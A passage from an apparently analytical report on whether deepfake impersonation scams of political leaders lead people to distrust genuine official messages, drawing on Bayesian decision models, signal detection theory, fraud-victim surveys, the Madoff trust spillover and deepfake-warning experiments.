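| Channel that is hard to enter | 100% | 1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 76.0% | 47.4% | 94% | 62% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 88.2% | 26.7% | 97% | 77% |

The viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study do slightly better than the worked example, but only by rejecting many genuine clips. With nine genuine clips per fake, they would reject about 22 genuine clips and 5 fakes out of every 100 clips, so about 80% of the clips they dismissed as fake would be real.

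The receiver also has to guess g, and people seem to guess badly. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, cites a 2018 Gallup survey in which Americans thought 65% of the news on social media was misinformation, compared with 39% in newspapers and on television and radio. *The news we use*, a review of psychology experiments, cites an estimate that fake news makes up less than 1% of the news people consume. The survey and the estimate use different definitions, and false news differs from impersonation, but the gap is very large. Someone who assumed that 65% of a leader's videos were fake would give a video that passed the 80% check only a 40% chance of being genuine.

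### When the odds are good enough to act

A receiver who is 92% sure still has to decide what to do. Call the cost of obeying a fake F and the cost of ignoring a genuine message G. If p is the probability that the message is genuine, obeying carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and ignoring carries one of p × G. Obeying is better when

p > F ÷ (F + G)

If a message in a minister's name asks for a money transfer, obeying a fake might do 100 units of harm, while ignoring a genuine request does 1, since a real government will ask again. Obeying then does less expected harm only if the probability that the message is genuine is above a threshold of 100/101, or about 99%. For an order to evacuate, obeying a fake might waste a night, a harm of 1, while ignoring a genuine order might leave someone in the path of a flood, a harm of 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%.

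So the same 92% chance that a message is genuine is far too low to justify the transfer but far more than enough to justify evacuating. Even the hard-to-enter channel, with equal numbers of fake and genuine messages, only just reaches the threshold for the transfer. The resident in the flood zone would do better to leave whenever an order passed her check, even if she faced 62 fake orders for every genuine one and 80% of the fakes fooled her. The losses assumed here are invented, and frightened people may not weigh them this way. They still show that we can learn little about harm from a survey finding of "30% doubt official messages" without knowing which messages people doubt and by how much.

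*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses the term "decision proportionality" for the same idea, that evidence should be stronger when acting on it has more serious consequences. The p in the formula covers only where the message came from, so a genuine evacuation order can still be wrong.

The receiver can also check the message before acting. Suppose calling a helpline carries a loss of 0.1 units and always gives the right answer. If a transfer request has a 92% chance of being genuine, obeying it carries an expected loss of about 8 units, ignoring it about 0.9 and checking it 0.1, so the receiver should call. For an evacuation order with the same odds, leaving at once carries an expected loss of about 0.08, which is less than the loss from calling, and the delay does more harm if the water is rising. Checking first is therefore good advice for requests for money, but it can be bad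 advice in a flood.

The harm from each kind of error may also explain why people lean towards one answer at all. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a paper on paranoia, cites the view that this lean is an adaptive way to avoid the more harmful error. A public that grows warier of money requests after a wave of scams may be responding in line with the formula.

### A shift in the cutoff and a loss of discernment

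Signal detection theory distinguishes a tendency to judge messages fake from a reduced ability to tell genuine messages from fakes. In this theory, each message gives the receiver an impression of how genuine it seems. Genuine messages seem more genuine on average, but some fakes seem more genuine than some real messages, so the receiver has to pick a cutoff and accept whatever falls above it.

The theory measures discernment by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

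- d′ = z(share of genuine accepted) + z(share of fakes rejected)
- criterion = ½ × [z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine accepted)]

A positive criterion means that a person tends to call things fake. These two numbers serve the same purpose as the discernment and skepticism-bias scores for ratings, but they suit yes-or-no answers better because they account for the fact that a gain from 97% to 99% is harder than one from 50% to 52%.

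The percentages that Müller and Choong report for the speech game suggest that the 2026 players were worse than the 2021 players at telling fake clips from genuine ones, although the two researchers believe that the 2026 players are no worse at hearing flaws in the fakes. Discernment (d′) fell from 1.21 to 0.92, while the criterion moved from zero to 0.10, towards answering "fake". If only the criterion had moved, enough to bring accuracy on genuine clips down to 64.1%, the players would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%. If they had only lost discernment, they would have scored about 68% on both kinds of clip. Roughly 5 of the 8.6 points they lost on genuine speech therefore correspond to poorer discernment, and the rest to a lean towards "fake".

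The likely reason is that fakes have improved. Players caught 65.4% of fake clips from commercial services and from systems built like language models, against 74.9% from older designs. The calculation is rough, since it pools all players and the game deliberately shows difficult fakes more often. Still, it means that people can come to reject more genuine speech because fakes are harder to detect, without becoming more suspicious by temperament.

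Lessons about misinformation can change how readily people believe a message without making them better at telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of experiments with Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks of fake-news producers. In all but two cases, players became more reluctant to call headlines true but no better at telling true ones from false.

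### A formal model of the liar's dividend

A politician who falsely calls a genuine recording fake profits from the same arithmetic. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the liar's dividend as a Bayesian inference. They imagine a voter who sees a political recording that a platform's fake detector has let through and that carries no provenance credentials, the signed data that records who made a file. In the letters used above, with v for the share of genuine recordings that do carry credentials, the probability that the recording is genuine is

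P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = g(1 − v)a ÷ [g(1 − v)a + (1 − g)b]

The liar's dividend is 1 minus this probability. If v is zero, the formula is the same as the one for any message.

Darapaneni and colleagues let the detector wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings throughout. When no genuine recordings carry credentials, their results are:

- one recording in ten is fake and the detector catches 70% of fakes: 97%
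- three in ten are fake, same detector: 88%
- three in ten are fake and the detector catches 90%: 96%

If 90% of genuine recordings carry credentials, the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine drops to 69%, even with the better detector, because a genuine recording would probably have been signed. Darapaneni and colleagues think credentials ought to work this way, since it gives politicians a reason to sign whatever they want people to believe.

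The detector figures are optimistic for video. Shykula and colleagues tried nine published detectors on their clips. The best one, when set to make both kinds of error equally often, misclassified 35.9% of genuine clips and the same share of fakes. On an older collection of face-swaps and talking faces, its error rate was 16.9%. With the newer rate and three fakes in ten, the model's 88% falls to 81%. Fake audio may be easier to detect, at least in the laboratory. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, although they warn that such tools do poorly on unfamiliar voice systems.

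Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model has a bigger weakness, since voters may not update their beliefs at all. They cite research finding that fake news mostly reaches people who are already persuaded and has little measured effect on opinion. Experiments with headlines are more encouraging for the model. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants read news feeds made up mostly of true or mostly of false headlines, in a ratio of 80 to 20 according to *The news we use*. They made more and faster errors on whichever kind was rarer, so people who had seen mostly fakes rejected more true headlines. The researchers attributed this to first impressions that work like Bayesian starting probabilities and persist to some extent. *The news we use* also describes an experiment by Altay and colleagues, who varied the share of fake headlines from 17% to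 83%. More fakes lowered trust in the media but did not change how well participants told true headlines from false ones.

So people do adjust, at least to a feed they have just read. But participants in those experiments judged whether headlines were true, not whether a leader had really spoken.

The model also holds the share of fakes fixed, although fakers choose where to send them, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) describes a game in which the sender decides whether to deceive a receiver who has a detector, such as an email program's phishing warning. When nearly all senders are of one type, the detector does not change the possible stable outcomes. When the types are more evenly mixed, no stable outcome remains in which honest and dishonest senders all send the same message. For leader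 scams, this suggests that the share of fakes will change, because scammers have most to gain on channels that people trust and anyone can enter, and less to gain once people stop believing the messages there.

Credentials can mislead a voter who is wrong about how many recordings carry them. Darapaneni and colleagues note that WhatsApp strips such data from files by default. Suppose a voter believes that 90% of genuine recordings are signed, but everything she sees has come through an app that removes the signatures. If three in ten recordings are fake and she uses the better detector, she will put the chance that a genuine clip is real at 69%, when the right figure is 96%.

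Whether a recording "passes" with a voter may depend on the voter's politics. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted what he said was a recording of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, talking to a deputy. The presenter accused al-Burhan of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that the audio was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments under the post and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and some believed the recording but explained it away. If that is typical, a and b differ between a politician's supporters and opponents, and a single figure for the liar's dividend averages over two audiences that may hardly overlap.

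### Where the doubt goes

Using one share of fakes for every political recording also assumes that doubt spreads from one kind of recording to another. The best-known reason to think it does comes from the philosopher Don Fallis, whose *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes have colours like those of the venomous coral snake, so the colours are a less reliable sign of danger than they would be if no mimics existed. By the same logic, every scam advert with the prime minister's face makes the face weaker evidence that any video is genuine, including one about a flood. A receiver who reasons this way keeps one estimate of g for everything that shows the prime minister.

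Some evidence suggests that people generalise in this way. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which measures against misinformation made people less likely to believe false statements but also more doubtful of true ones. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* summarises older work on lie detection that also found this. People normally believe what others tell them, but when experimenters made them suspicious of a sender, they caught more false messages and rejected more true ones.

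Harris argues that the suspicion a message deserves depends on how likely convincing fakes of its kind are, which depends largely on who would want to make them. He doubts that fakes make everything they resemble less credible, just as the lies common on a used-car lot are no reason to disbelieve someone there on an unrelated subject. A video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the politician uttering a platitude, because more people would want to fake the slur. By the same reasoning, a message in which a leader recommends a trading platform is suspect, while one in which a leader tells a town to boil its water is much less so, because a scammer has nothing to gain from faking it. In wartime, an enemy may also have reason to fake official instructions, as the fake video of Zelensky calling for surrender showed.

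Harris also thinks that trusted channels protect genuine videos. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, goes further and argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once one considers the social norms that govern recordings. In Thorson's experiments, headlines about misinformation made Americans trust news on social media less and print news more, with no measurable effect on political trust, so people seem to direct their doubt at particular channels. Someone who follows Harris's reasoning estimates g separately for each kind of request on each channel.

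Philosophers mostly ask which doubts would be justified, but a person can know that scammers do not fake flood warnings and still distrust one because the prime minister appears in it. Limiting doubt to the kinds of message that scammers fake can also go wrong when the fakes copy real offers, as the Indian welfare adverts did.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would show a random half of the participants scam adverts with a leader's face and tell them the adverts were fake, while the other half saw ordinary adverts. Everyone would then judge whether a mix of genuine and fake messages attributed to the same leader were real. Some messages would be about a government savings bond and others about an evacuation, and each kind would appear both as a social media clip and as an official phone alert. If doubt spills over, people who had seen the scams would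 reject more genuine messages of both kinds than the other group. If doubt is limited to investment offers, they would reject more of the bond messages only. If doubt follows the channel, they would reject more of both kinds on social media but not as phone alerts.

The researchers need the fakes to calculate d′ and the criterion for each kind of message, which show whether people have become warier or just more confused. The evacuation messages are the most useful for distinguishing the two accounts, because both predict more doubt about the savings bond.

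## Whether impersonation fraud makes people doubt real government messages

In the summer of 2022, DeLiema, Robb and Wendel ran something close to half of that experiment. *What does trust have to do with it?* (2024) tested whether people could tell genuine messages from fakes. Many of the messages carried the name of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays Americans' retirement and disability benefits. The study compared people who said an impostor had already taken their money with people who had lost nothing, rather than first showing scams to a random half of the participants. The SSA, the federal agency that scammers impersonated most at the time, funded the study.

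### People who had lost money to an impostor

The researchers recruited two samples of about 1,200 Americans each through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer online surveys. Each sample matched the country's mix of ages, sexes and races, although it had too few Hispanic people. Participants went through four steps:

1. They rated statements such as "the Social Security Administration is trustworthy" from 1 to 7, and answered similar questions about the federal government and about buying and sharing information online.
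2. They read one of four texts, which the researchers assigned at random. Two of the texts taught people how to spot fakes.
3. They labelled ten mock emails, websites and letters as real or as scams. Half were real.
4. They said whether impostors had ever contacted them and whether they had lost money.

The questions about fraud came last so that they could not influence the answers about trust. In the second sample, the labelling test came a median of 19 days after the reading.

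Impostors had targeted about 91% of participants, and 5.8% had lost money. In the first sample, victims scored 0.10 points lower than other people on trust in the SSA, after adjustment for age, income, education and other traits. A gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if victims and non-victims did not really differ (p = 0.53). In the second sample, victims scored 0.13 points higher. The average of the two differences is almost exactly zero, give or take about 0.2 points. Individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.3 points. Based on this study, a large loss of trust among victims is unlikely.

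The result for online transactions is less clear. Victims trusted them slightly less in both samples, by 0.08 and 0.15 points, but chance could explain either gap. An earlier summary of the project, *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration and E-Government* (2022), reports an inconsistent relationship between past fraud and trust in online transactions. Victims may come to distrust the internet while their opinion of the agency stays the same.

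Victims also showed no more undue mistrust of genuine messages than other people did, but this evidence is weaker. The comparison covered only people who had read neither of the training texts, and in the first sample only about 37 of them were victims. Each judged five genuine messages, so a real difference of five percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Only three of the five messages came from the government (the SSA's home page, an email about replacing a Social Security card, and a letter announcing a phone call about Medicare), and none of them was urgent.

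Overall, untrained people called about 23% of the genuine messages fake. Based on the accuracy figures that DeLiema and colleagues report, they caught only a little over half of the scams. They believed fakes more often than they doubted genuine messages, the reverse of what Pfänder and Altay found for news. That balance depends on how convincing the researchers made the fakes. Still, people whom impostors had contacted for years had not come to reject every message.

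### Training that reduced undue mistrust

Because DeLiema and colleagues assigned people to four groups at random, they could also measure whether lessons about scams make people doubt genuine messages. The comparison group read about internet addiction. The second group read a text that used the Ebola virus to explain why public trust in the government matters. The third read tips on spotting fake websites and emails. The fourth read the same tips and then practised on eight mock messages, learning after each one whether they had been right and what to look for.

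| What people read or did | Genuine messages called fake | Scams caught, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Text on internet addiction | 22.6% | – |
| Text on why trusting the government matters | 22.9% | +2.3 points |
| Written tips | 16.9% | +2.4 points |
| Written tips and practice | 18.8% | +15.1 points |

Both kinds of training made people doubt genuine messages less. Written tips lowered this error by 5.7 points and practice by 3.7, a difference within the range of chance. The text that only argued for trusting the government had no effect, so an appeal for trust seems to do less than showing people what to check.

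After 19 days the benefit of the written tips had disappeared. People who had practised were still about 5 points less likely than the comparison group to call a genuine message fake. But their advantage at catching scams had shrunk from 12.8 points to 4.9, compared with the group that read about trusting the government. About a sixth of the second sample never returned for the test, and those who did may have been more conscientious than average.

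The training did not help people judge paper letters. The untrained comparison group labelled only 54% of letters correctly, little better than guessing, and the trained group did no better. The training had taught people to check web addresses and email headers, which show who really sent a message, but a letter has neither. A reposted video of a prime minister also has neither, so this kind of training would probably do little against adverts that use leaders' faces. Training for such videos would need to teach other cues, such as what the speaker asks viewers to do.

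### Why victims' trust does not settle the question

Comparing victims with non-victims can miss a loss of trust that both groups share. If years of fake calls had lowered every American's trust in the SSA by half a point, the study would have found no gap between the two groups. DeLiema and colleagues raise this possibility, but they could not measure the effect of exposure alone because impostors had targeted 91% of the sample. The remaining 9%, about a hundred people per sample, may include some who had met impostors without noticing.

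Victims may also have started out more trusting than other people. If their trust began half a point above average and the fraud lowered it by half a point, it would now look average. One victim Gallup interviewed, a woman in her 20s, lost money on a fake site for registering her car. She hesitated when it asked for her bank details but went ahead because she believed it was the government's website. Her trust in government sites helped the scammers, and a survey taken only afterwards could not show how much of that trust she had lost.

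Other research on victims has the same problem. A study that questions people once, after the fraud, cannot separate the effects of the fraud from what they were like before. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 older people in Ontario and found that fraud victims trusted other people about as much as non-victims did. By contrast, *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, links being defrauded to more suspicion and lower trust in people generally, and finds that the sense of betrayal predicts distress more consistently than the amount lost.

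DeLiema and colleagues also defined victims broadly, counting people who had lost money to someone posing as the SSA, the tax authority, another government agency, their employer or another organisation, or to a seller of fraudulent goods. Someone cheated by a fake online shop has no particular reason to distrust a pensions agency. The researchers did not ask about scams in the name of a president or minister, so the study provides little evidence on whether impersonating a leader makes people doubt the real one.

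Paid online surveys miss people who gave up on the internet after a fraud, since they would not be on Prolific. Such people exist, according to *Designing services for people who've lost trust online* (2026), by a designer who works on a British government service that helps people pay for things. The designer describes users who stop halfway through a payment to check whether it is real, phone in a panic to confirm that it went through, or avoid paying online altogether. These observations come from user research, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The same team added a screen explaining why the service asks for a National Insurance number, Britain's equivalent of a Social Security number. The screen made the process longer, but users felt more confident.

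### How the Madoff fraud affected people it did not rob

To measure how fraud affects people who only hear about it, researchers need to compare groups with different amounts of exposure. The collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in December 2008 made such a comparison possible. Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, had paid earlier investors with new investors' money, and a court later ordered restitution of $17 billion. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used a court list of his clients to map more than 10,000 victims, who were concentrated in the Northeast, southern Florida and parts of California.

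Gurun and colleagues then tracked the money managed by 3,951 other investment advisers from 2006 to 2010, leaving out firms accused of investing with Madoff. Clients in places with many victims withdrew more than clients elsewhere, as would be expected if the scandal had damaged trust in advisers generally. Where the number of victims per head was one standard deviation higher, advisers managed 4.9% less money than they otherwise would have. Across the industry this came to about $363 billion, and the direct victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of it. Bank branches in postcodes with more victims took in about 4% more deposits. The researchers found no sign that the money had come back four years later.

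The financial crisis happened at the same time, and Madoff's clients were older and richer than most people. Either fact could have caused withdrawals in the same places. Gurun and colleagues therefore compared advisers within the same state and year, and repeated the analysis on groups matched for age, wealth and religion. The effect remained, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the fraud came to light.

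The doubt spread more through personal connections than through the news. The extra deposits faded within about ten miles of a bank branch, and the withdrawals were concentrated in places with large Jewish communities, where Madoff had found many of his clients. Leader scams could spread doubt in the same way. A victim's children and neighbours may become warier than a stranger who reads about the case, even though the stranger sees the same adverts.

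This is good evidence that fraud can make people avoid honest, uninvolved firms. It applies only partly to leader scams, because Madoff was not an impostor. Investors learned that a real, registered adviser had robbed his clients, which is a good reason to worry about other advisers. Someone who learns that an advert with Christopher Luxon's face was fake has learned nothing bad about Luxon. Investors could also easily move their savings to a bank, but people who doubt a tax office's messages can't pay their taxes to a different government, so they can only ignore the messages or check them.

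Gurun and colleagues also found, using Gallup surveys, that people who were more exposed to the Madoff fraud lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, though only among graduates and people with higher incomes. Some victims blamed the regulator, which had ignored repeated warnings about Madoff. Governments could lose trust in the same way if they fail to stop impostors. Gallup found that 82% of American adults think the government does too little to prevent scams. In a February 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC, 2026), only 24% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal law enforcement to help people who report a scam, compared with 47% for banks and card companies. Neither poll shows whether opinions were better before the scams multiplied.

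### Surveys of ignored calls and messages

Many surveys ask people whether fear of scams has made them ignore something genuine. Truecaller's *80% of Americans Ignore Important Calls Out of Fear of Scams* (2026), based on an online survey of 1,614 American adults, found that 82% had ignored important calls or texts because they feared a scam, up from 59% in the company's 2024 survey. Truecaller makes an app that identifies callers and blocks unwanted calls, and the announcement advises readers to download one.

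There are reasons to doubt the 23-point rise apart from the company's interest. Centiment ran the 2026 survey, but another polling firm, Harris, ran Truecaller's January 2024 surveys, according to *The True Cost of Spam and Scam Calls in America* (LaMont, 2024). Firms draw on different pools of volunteers, so part of the rise may reflect who answered. The 2026 answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026), also written for Truecaller, reports that the 82% figure covers the past year, yet only 75% said scammers had targeted them by call or text in that time. Either some people ignored important messages for fear of scams they had not received, or some answered imprecisely.

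People were also avoiding calls before voice cloning became cheap. In a 2019 survey for Truecaller's *Phone scams cause Americans to lose $10.5 billion in last 12 months*, 87% of Americans said they tried to answer only calls from numbers they recognised, and 61% worried about missing legitimate calls.

Other companies with something to sell have reported similar results:

- A survey of 1,000 Americans for the privacy company Cloaked, reported by Information Security Buzz, found that two-thirds had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number. One in three had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other healthcare provider.
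- Numeracle, which helps businesses show that their calls are genuine, found that 69% had missed, ignored or declined an important call because they did not trust caller ID, according to *Survey sheds light on caller ID's trust problem*.
- In Britain, 46% of adults told the software company Exclaimer that they had doubted whether a message was genuine, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Nearly half of UK adults question message authenticity*.
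- Nearly half of 2,000 people in another British poll had overlooked important and genuine emails because they took them for scams, according to The Independent's *UK adults so suspicious of scams they are now ignoring genuine emails*.

The agreement between these results gives them some support, but none of them separates government messages from calls by a dentist or a delivery driver. They also depend on people having later learned that a message they ignored was genuine and important, so a person who missed an official notice and never found out would answer no.

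A survey by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which has no product to sell, shows much less change. Ofcom used the same polling firm to ask about 2,100 people the same questions in August 2022 and early 2024. *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024) shows that in both years, 57% of mobile users who check the number before answering said they at least sometimes pick up when they do not recognise it. The share who said they received suspicious texts fell over the period. These results do not directly conflict with Truecaller's because they end before the rise that Truecaller reports. Ofcom was due to publish a newer round in March 2026.

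Among Ofcom's respondents who left some mobile calls unanswered, around seven in ten said they did not want to deal with marketing or suspicious callers, and about a third said an important caller would leave a message. That third are screening their calls, so a tax office that leaves a voicemail and sends a letter can still reach them, but a caller with an urgent warning may not.

Most people in the Ofcom survey judged whether a call or text was genuine by whether they were expecting it, how it was written, and whether it asked them to do something. These tests are reasonable for a message about a parcel, but a genuine emergency alert fails two of them because nobody expects it and it tells people to act at once.

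Interviews show that people who doubt genuine messages handle their doubts differently. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), one student who received many scam messages felt like reporting all of them as junk, but added that "in that case I'm losing the authentic messages". A man told Gallup that his mother, who had lost money through a fake text, now shows her family every text that seems to come from a bank. If one arrives in the morning, she waits until he gets home from school, so she reads genuine messages a few hours late.

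Only some of these experiences involve the government. AP-NORC found that 58% of Americans receive suspected scams every day. Among people who had received any, 38% said that some had claimed to come from a government official or agency, compared with 58% for parcel deliveries and 53% for banks and lenders. The 38% covers all officials and agencies, including the tax office, so the share who had received a scam impersonating a president or cabinet member must be smaller.

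Caroline Melear of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, takes unanswered official texts as a sign that people are starting to ignore the government. Her Government Executive article, *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, gives no figures on how many official texts go unanswered, but agencies could produce them. For example, a tax office that sends millions of reminders knows how many people respond, and it could compare response rates before and after a wave of fake messages. These figures would be stronger evidence than people's recollections of calls they didn't answer.

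### What trends in government trust can show

Most of the decline in Americans' trust in their government happened before deepfakes existed, so deepfakes did not cause it. DeLiema and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time in 1964, and 20% did in 2022.

Recent figures might look more suggestive of a link, because trust has fallen while impersonation scams have grown. An AP-NORC poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 found that 53% had little or no trust in federal information about education, up from 37% in 2019. About six in ten said the same about elections, foreign affairs and the environment (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026, *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them*).

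But the answers depend on who is president. Republicans' mistrust of federal information rose while Joe Biden was president and fell after Donald Trump returned, while Democrats' mistrust moved the other way. By 2026, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had low trust in federal information about crime. Scammers send fake toll notices to supporters of both parties, so scams cannot explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. The people quoted in the article attribute their distrust to changing health advice, political bias and the president's priorities, and none mentions fraud.

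Scams could still have lowered trust by a few points in both parties while politics caused much larger swings. A national trend cannot rule this out because it combines the effects of everything that influenced trust. Even if trust rose, it might have risen further without scams.

Timing is also a problem in Britain, where scammers started using Keir Starmer's face in the month he became prime minister. Any change in trust after July 2024 would mix the effect of the adverts with people's opinion of a new government. Comparisons between countries can mislead too, because impostors do best where people trust the authority they copy. The fake meeting in Singapore worked because the victim believed that the state would repay a loan. Countries with high trust may therefore attract more leader scams, and a simple comparison could make the scams look harmless or even good for trust.

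These polls also measure confidence in the government, not belief that a message is genuine. To find out whether scams make people doubt real messages, researchers would need to show the same people genuine official messages before and after a wave of fakes, both in places the scammers had reached and in places they had not. Scammers sometimes target only certain places, as when the people behind the Singapore campaign showed their adverts only to internet addresses in that country.

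## What seeing or being warned about deepfakes does to trust

Researchers can randomly choose who sees a fake and then compare the groups, so they do not have to guess what people were like before a fraud. Leader scams might affect trust in two ways, which these experiments need to separate. The adverts show people fakes, and warnings about the adverts tell people that fakes are common. People who believe an advert and later learn that it was fake have experienced both.

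### Seeing a fake

Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiment that measures trust in government most directly. In June 2023 they recruited 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans and showed some of them a fake social media post with a picture of a collapsed bridge, which the post placed in Detroit or in the west of Singapore.

The picture raised Americans' average distrust by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. That is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24), and with groups this size the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a point. In Singapore, people who saw the picture averaged 2.46 and those who saw nothing averaged 2.51. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the contrast to the more polarised media and politics of the United States. But a clear result in only one country does not establish that the countries differ. By a rough calculation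 from the published averages, if the picture had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide between the two measured effects about 8% of the time.

Participants rated a single statement about "the government", which an American could take to mean the city, the state or Washington. They did not say whether they believed the picture, and the published procedure does not include telling them it was fake before they answered. Most likely, some of them thought a bridge had collapsed and blamed the authorities. The experiment therefore suggests that false bad news can lower confidence in a government. It does not test whether fakes make people doubt genuine messages, since people who take a fake for real have no reason to start doubting them.

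An earlier British experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick is a common source for the claim that deepfakes create uncertainty. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, includes it among eight studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs. The 2,005 adults in the experiment each watched one of three versions of a video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Two versions left out the ending, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Overall, only 16% of participants thought Obama had really said it, but 33% were unsure. Without the ending, 35% to 37% were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the whole video.

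People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. However, the experiment randomised which video people watched, not whether they were unsure, so the unsure people may have differed in other ways. Average trust differed by only about 0.01 on a four-point scale between the versions. Everyone saw some version of the fake, so the results cannot show how seeing one compares with seeing none.

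### Fakes that do damage even when viewers doubt them

A deepfake can lower viewers' opinion of a politician even if they don't believe it. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They questioned more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times over a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). Some of the Americans watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Some of the Dutch watched a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extremist speech against immigrants.

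Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most among people who had supported them. A second viewing lowered Americans' opinions further without making the claims seem more believable. Opinions had mostly recovered by the end of the week. A fact-check right after the video lowered belief in it further but did not restore the politician's reputation, and a media-literacy warning beforehand had almost no effect.

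Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found a similar pattern with a sitting leader, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They showed 802 Austrians a post containing either a genuine video of her, the same video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited version or a deepfake. Participants rated the crude edit and the deepfake low in credibility but still formed a false belief about her, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of her.

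The evidence on whether corrections repair this kind of damage is mixed. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants that used fake videos implicating an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Journalists' fact-checks greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. A factual accusation may be easier to correct than the impression left by an extremist speech, which could explain the difference from the Dutch and American results.

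These experiments concern confidence in a politician, which can fall without making anyone doubt a genuine message. Most scam adverts also show a leader offering people something, which probably harms the leader's reputation less than a racist speech would. The advert in which a fake Rishi Sunak confessed to secret earnings is closer to the scandals that Dan tested, so viewers who recognised it as fake might still have thought a little worse of him for a few days.

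### Finding out afterwards

Some people learn that an advert with a prime minister's face was fake only after clicking on it. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, recreated a similar experience with 951 people in Germany. Participants heard or watched a genuine or deepfake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They rated the credibility of media in general before and after the researchers revealed whether the item was genuine.

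Credibility fell among people who learned that their item was fake, whatever its format, but did not change among those whose item was genuine. This is more direct evidence of spillover than the bridge experiment provides, because doubt spread from one fake to unrelated media. People also became less confident that they could tell real from fake, even if they had seen only a genuine item, so simply raising the subject may be enough to make people unsure of themselves.

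Participants gave their ratings right after the researchers admitted to a trick, and may have been annoyed or guessed what answer the researchers wanted. They also rated media as a whole, so the drop could be much smaller for a tax office's website.

### What a general warning does

Far more people hear about leader scams than fall for them. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes a 2020 test of a warning like those in news reports. The warning, placed above a political video, told viewers that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. It did not say that the video itself was fake.

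In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that a computer had faked the video. Warning participants about deepfakes raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance, so the warning made people doubt both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

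The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 Americans, the warning raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered, by 14.1 percentage points, the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion.

Ternovski and colleagues deliberately chose a clip that would seem out of character, and they included only people who knew which party Romney belonged to. If Harris is right that suspicion should depend on what a faker would gain, a warning should affect this kind of video most. It might have a much smaller effect on a video of a minister telling people to boil their water, because people expect ministers to do that. On the other hand, nearly a quarter of the people who saw no warning already thought the Romney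 clip was fake, and another 46% neither agreed nor disagreed.

In the experiments with fake confessions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a general warning did not make people more likely to call the video fake. But *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much like the one with political videos. The researchers randomly assigned some of 897 Canadian adults to watch short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Those participants called more online news false but were no better at separating true stories from false ones. The videos gave no advice on spotting the tools' output.

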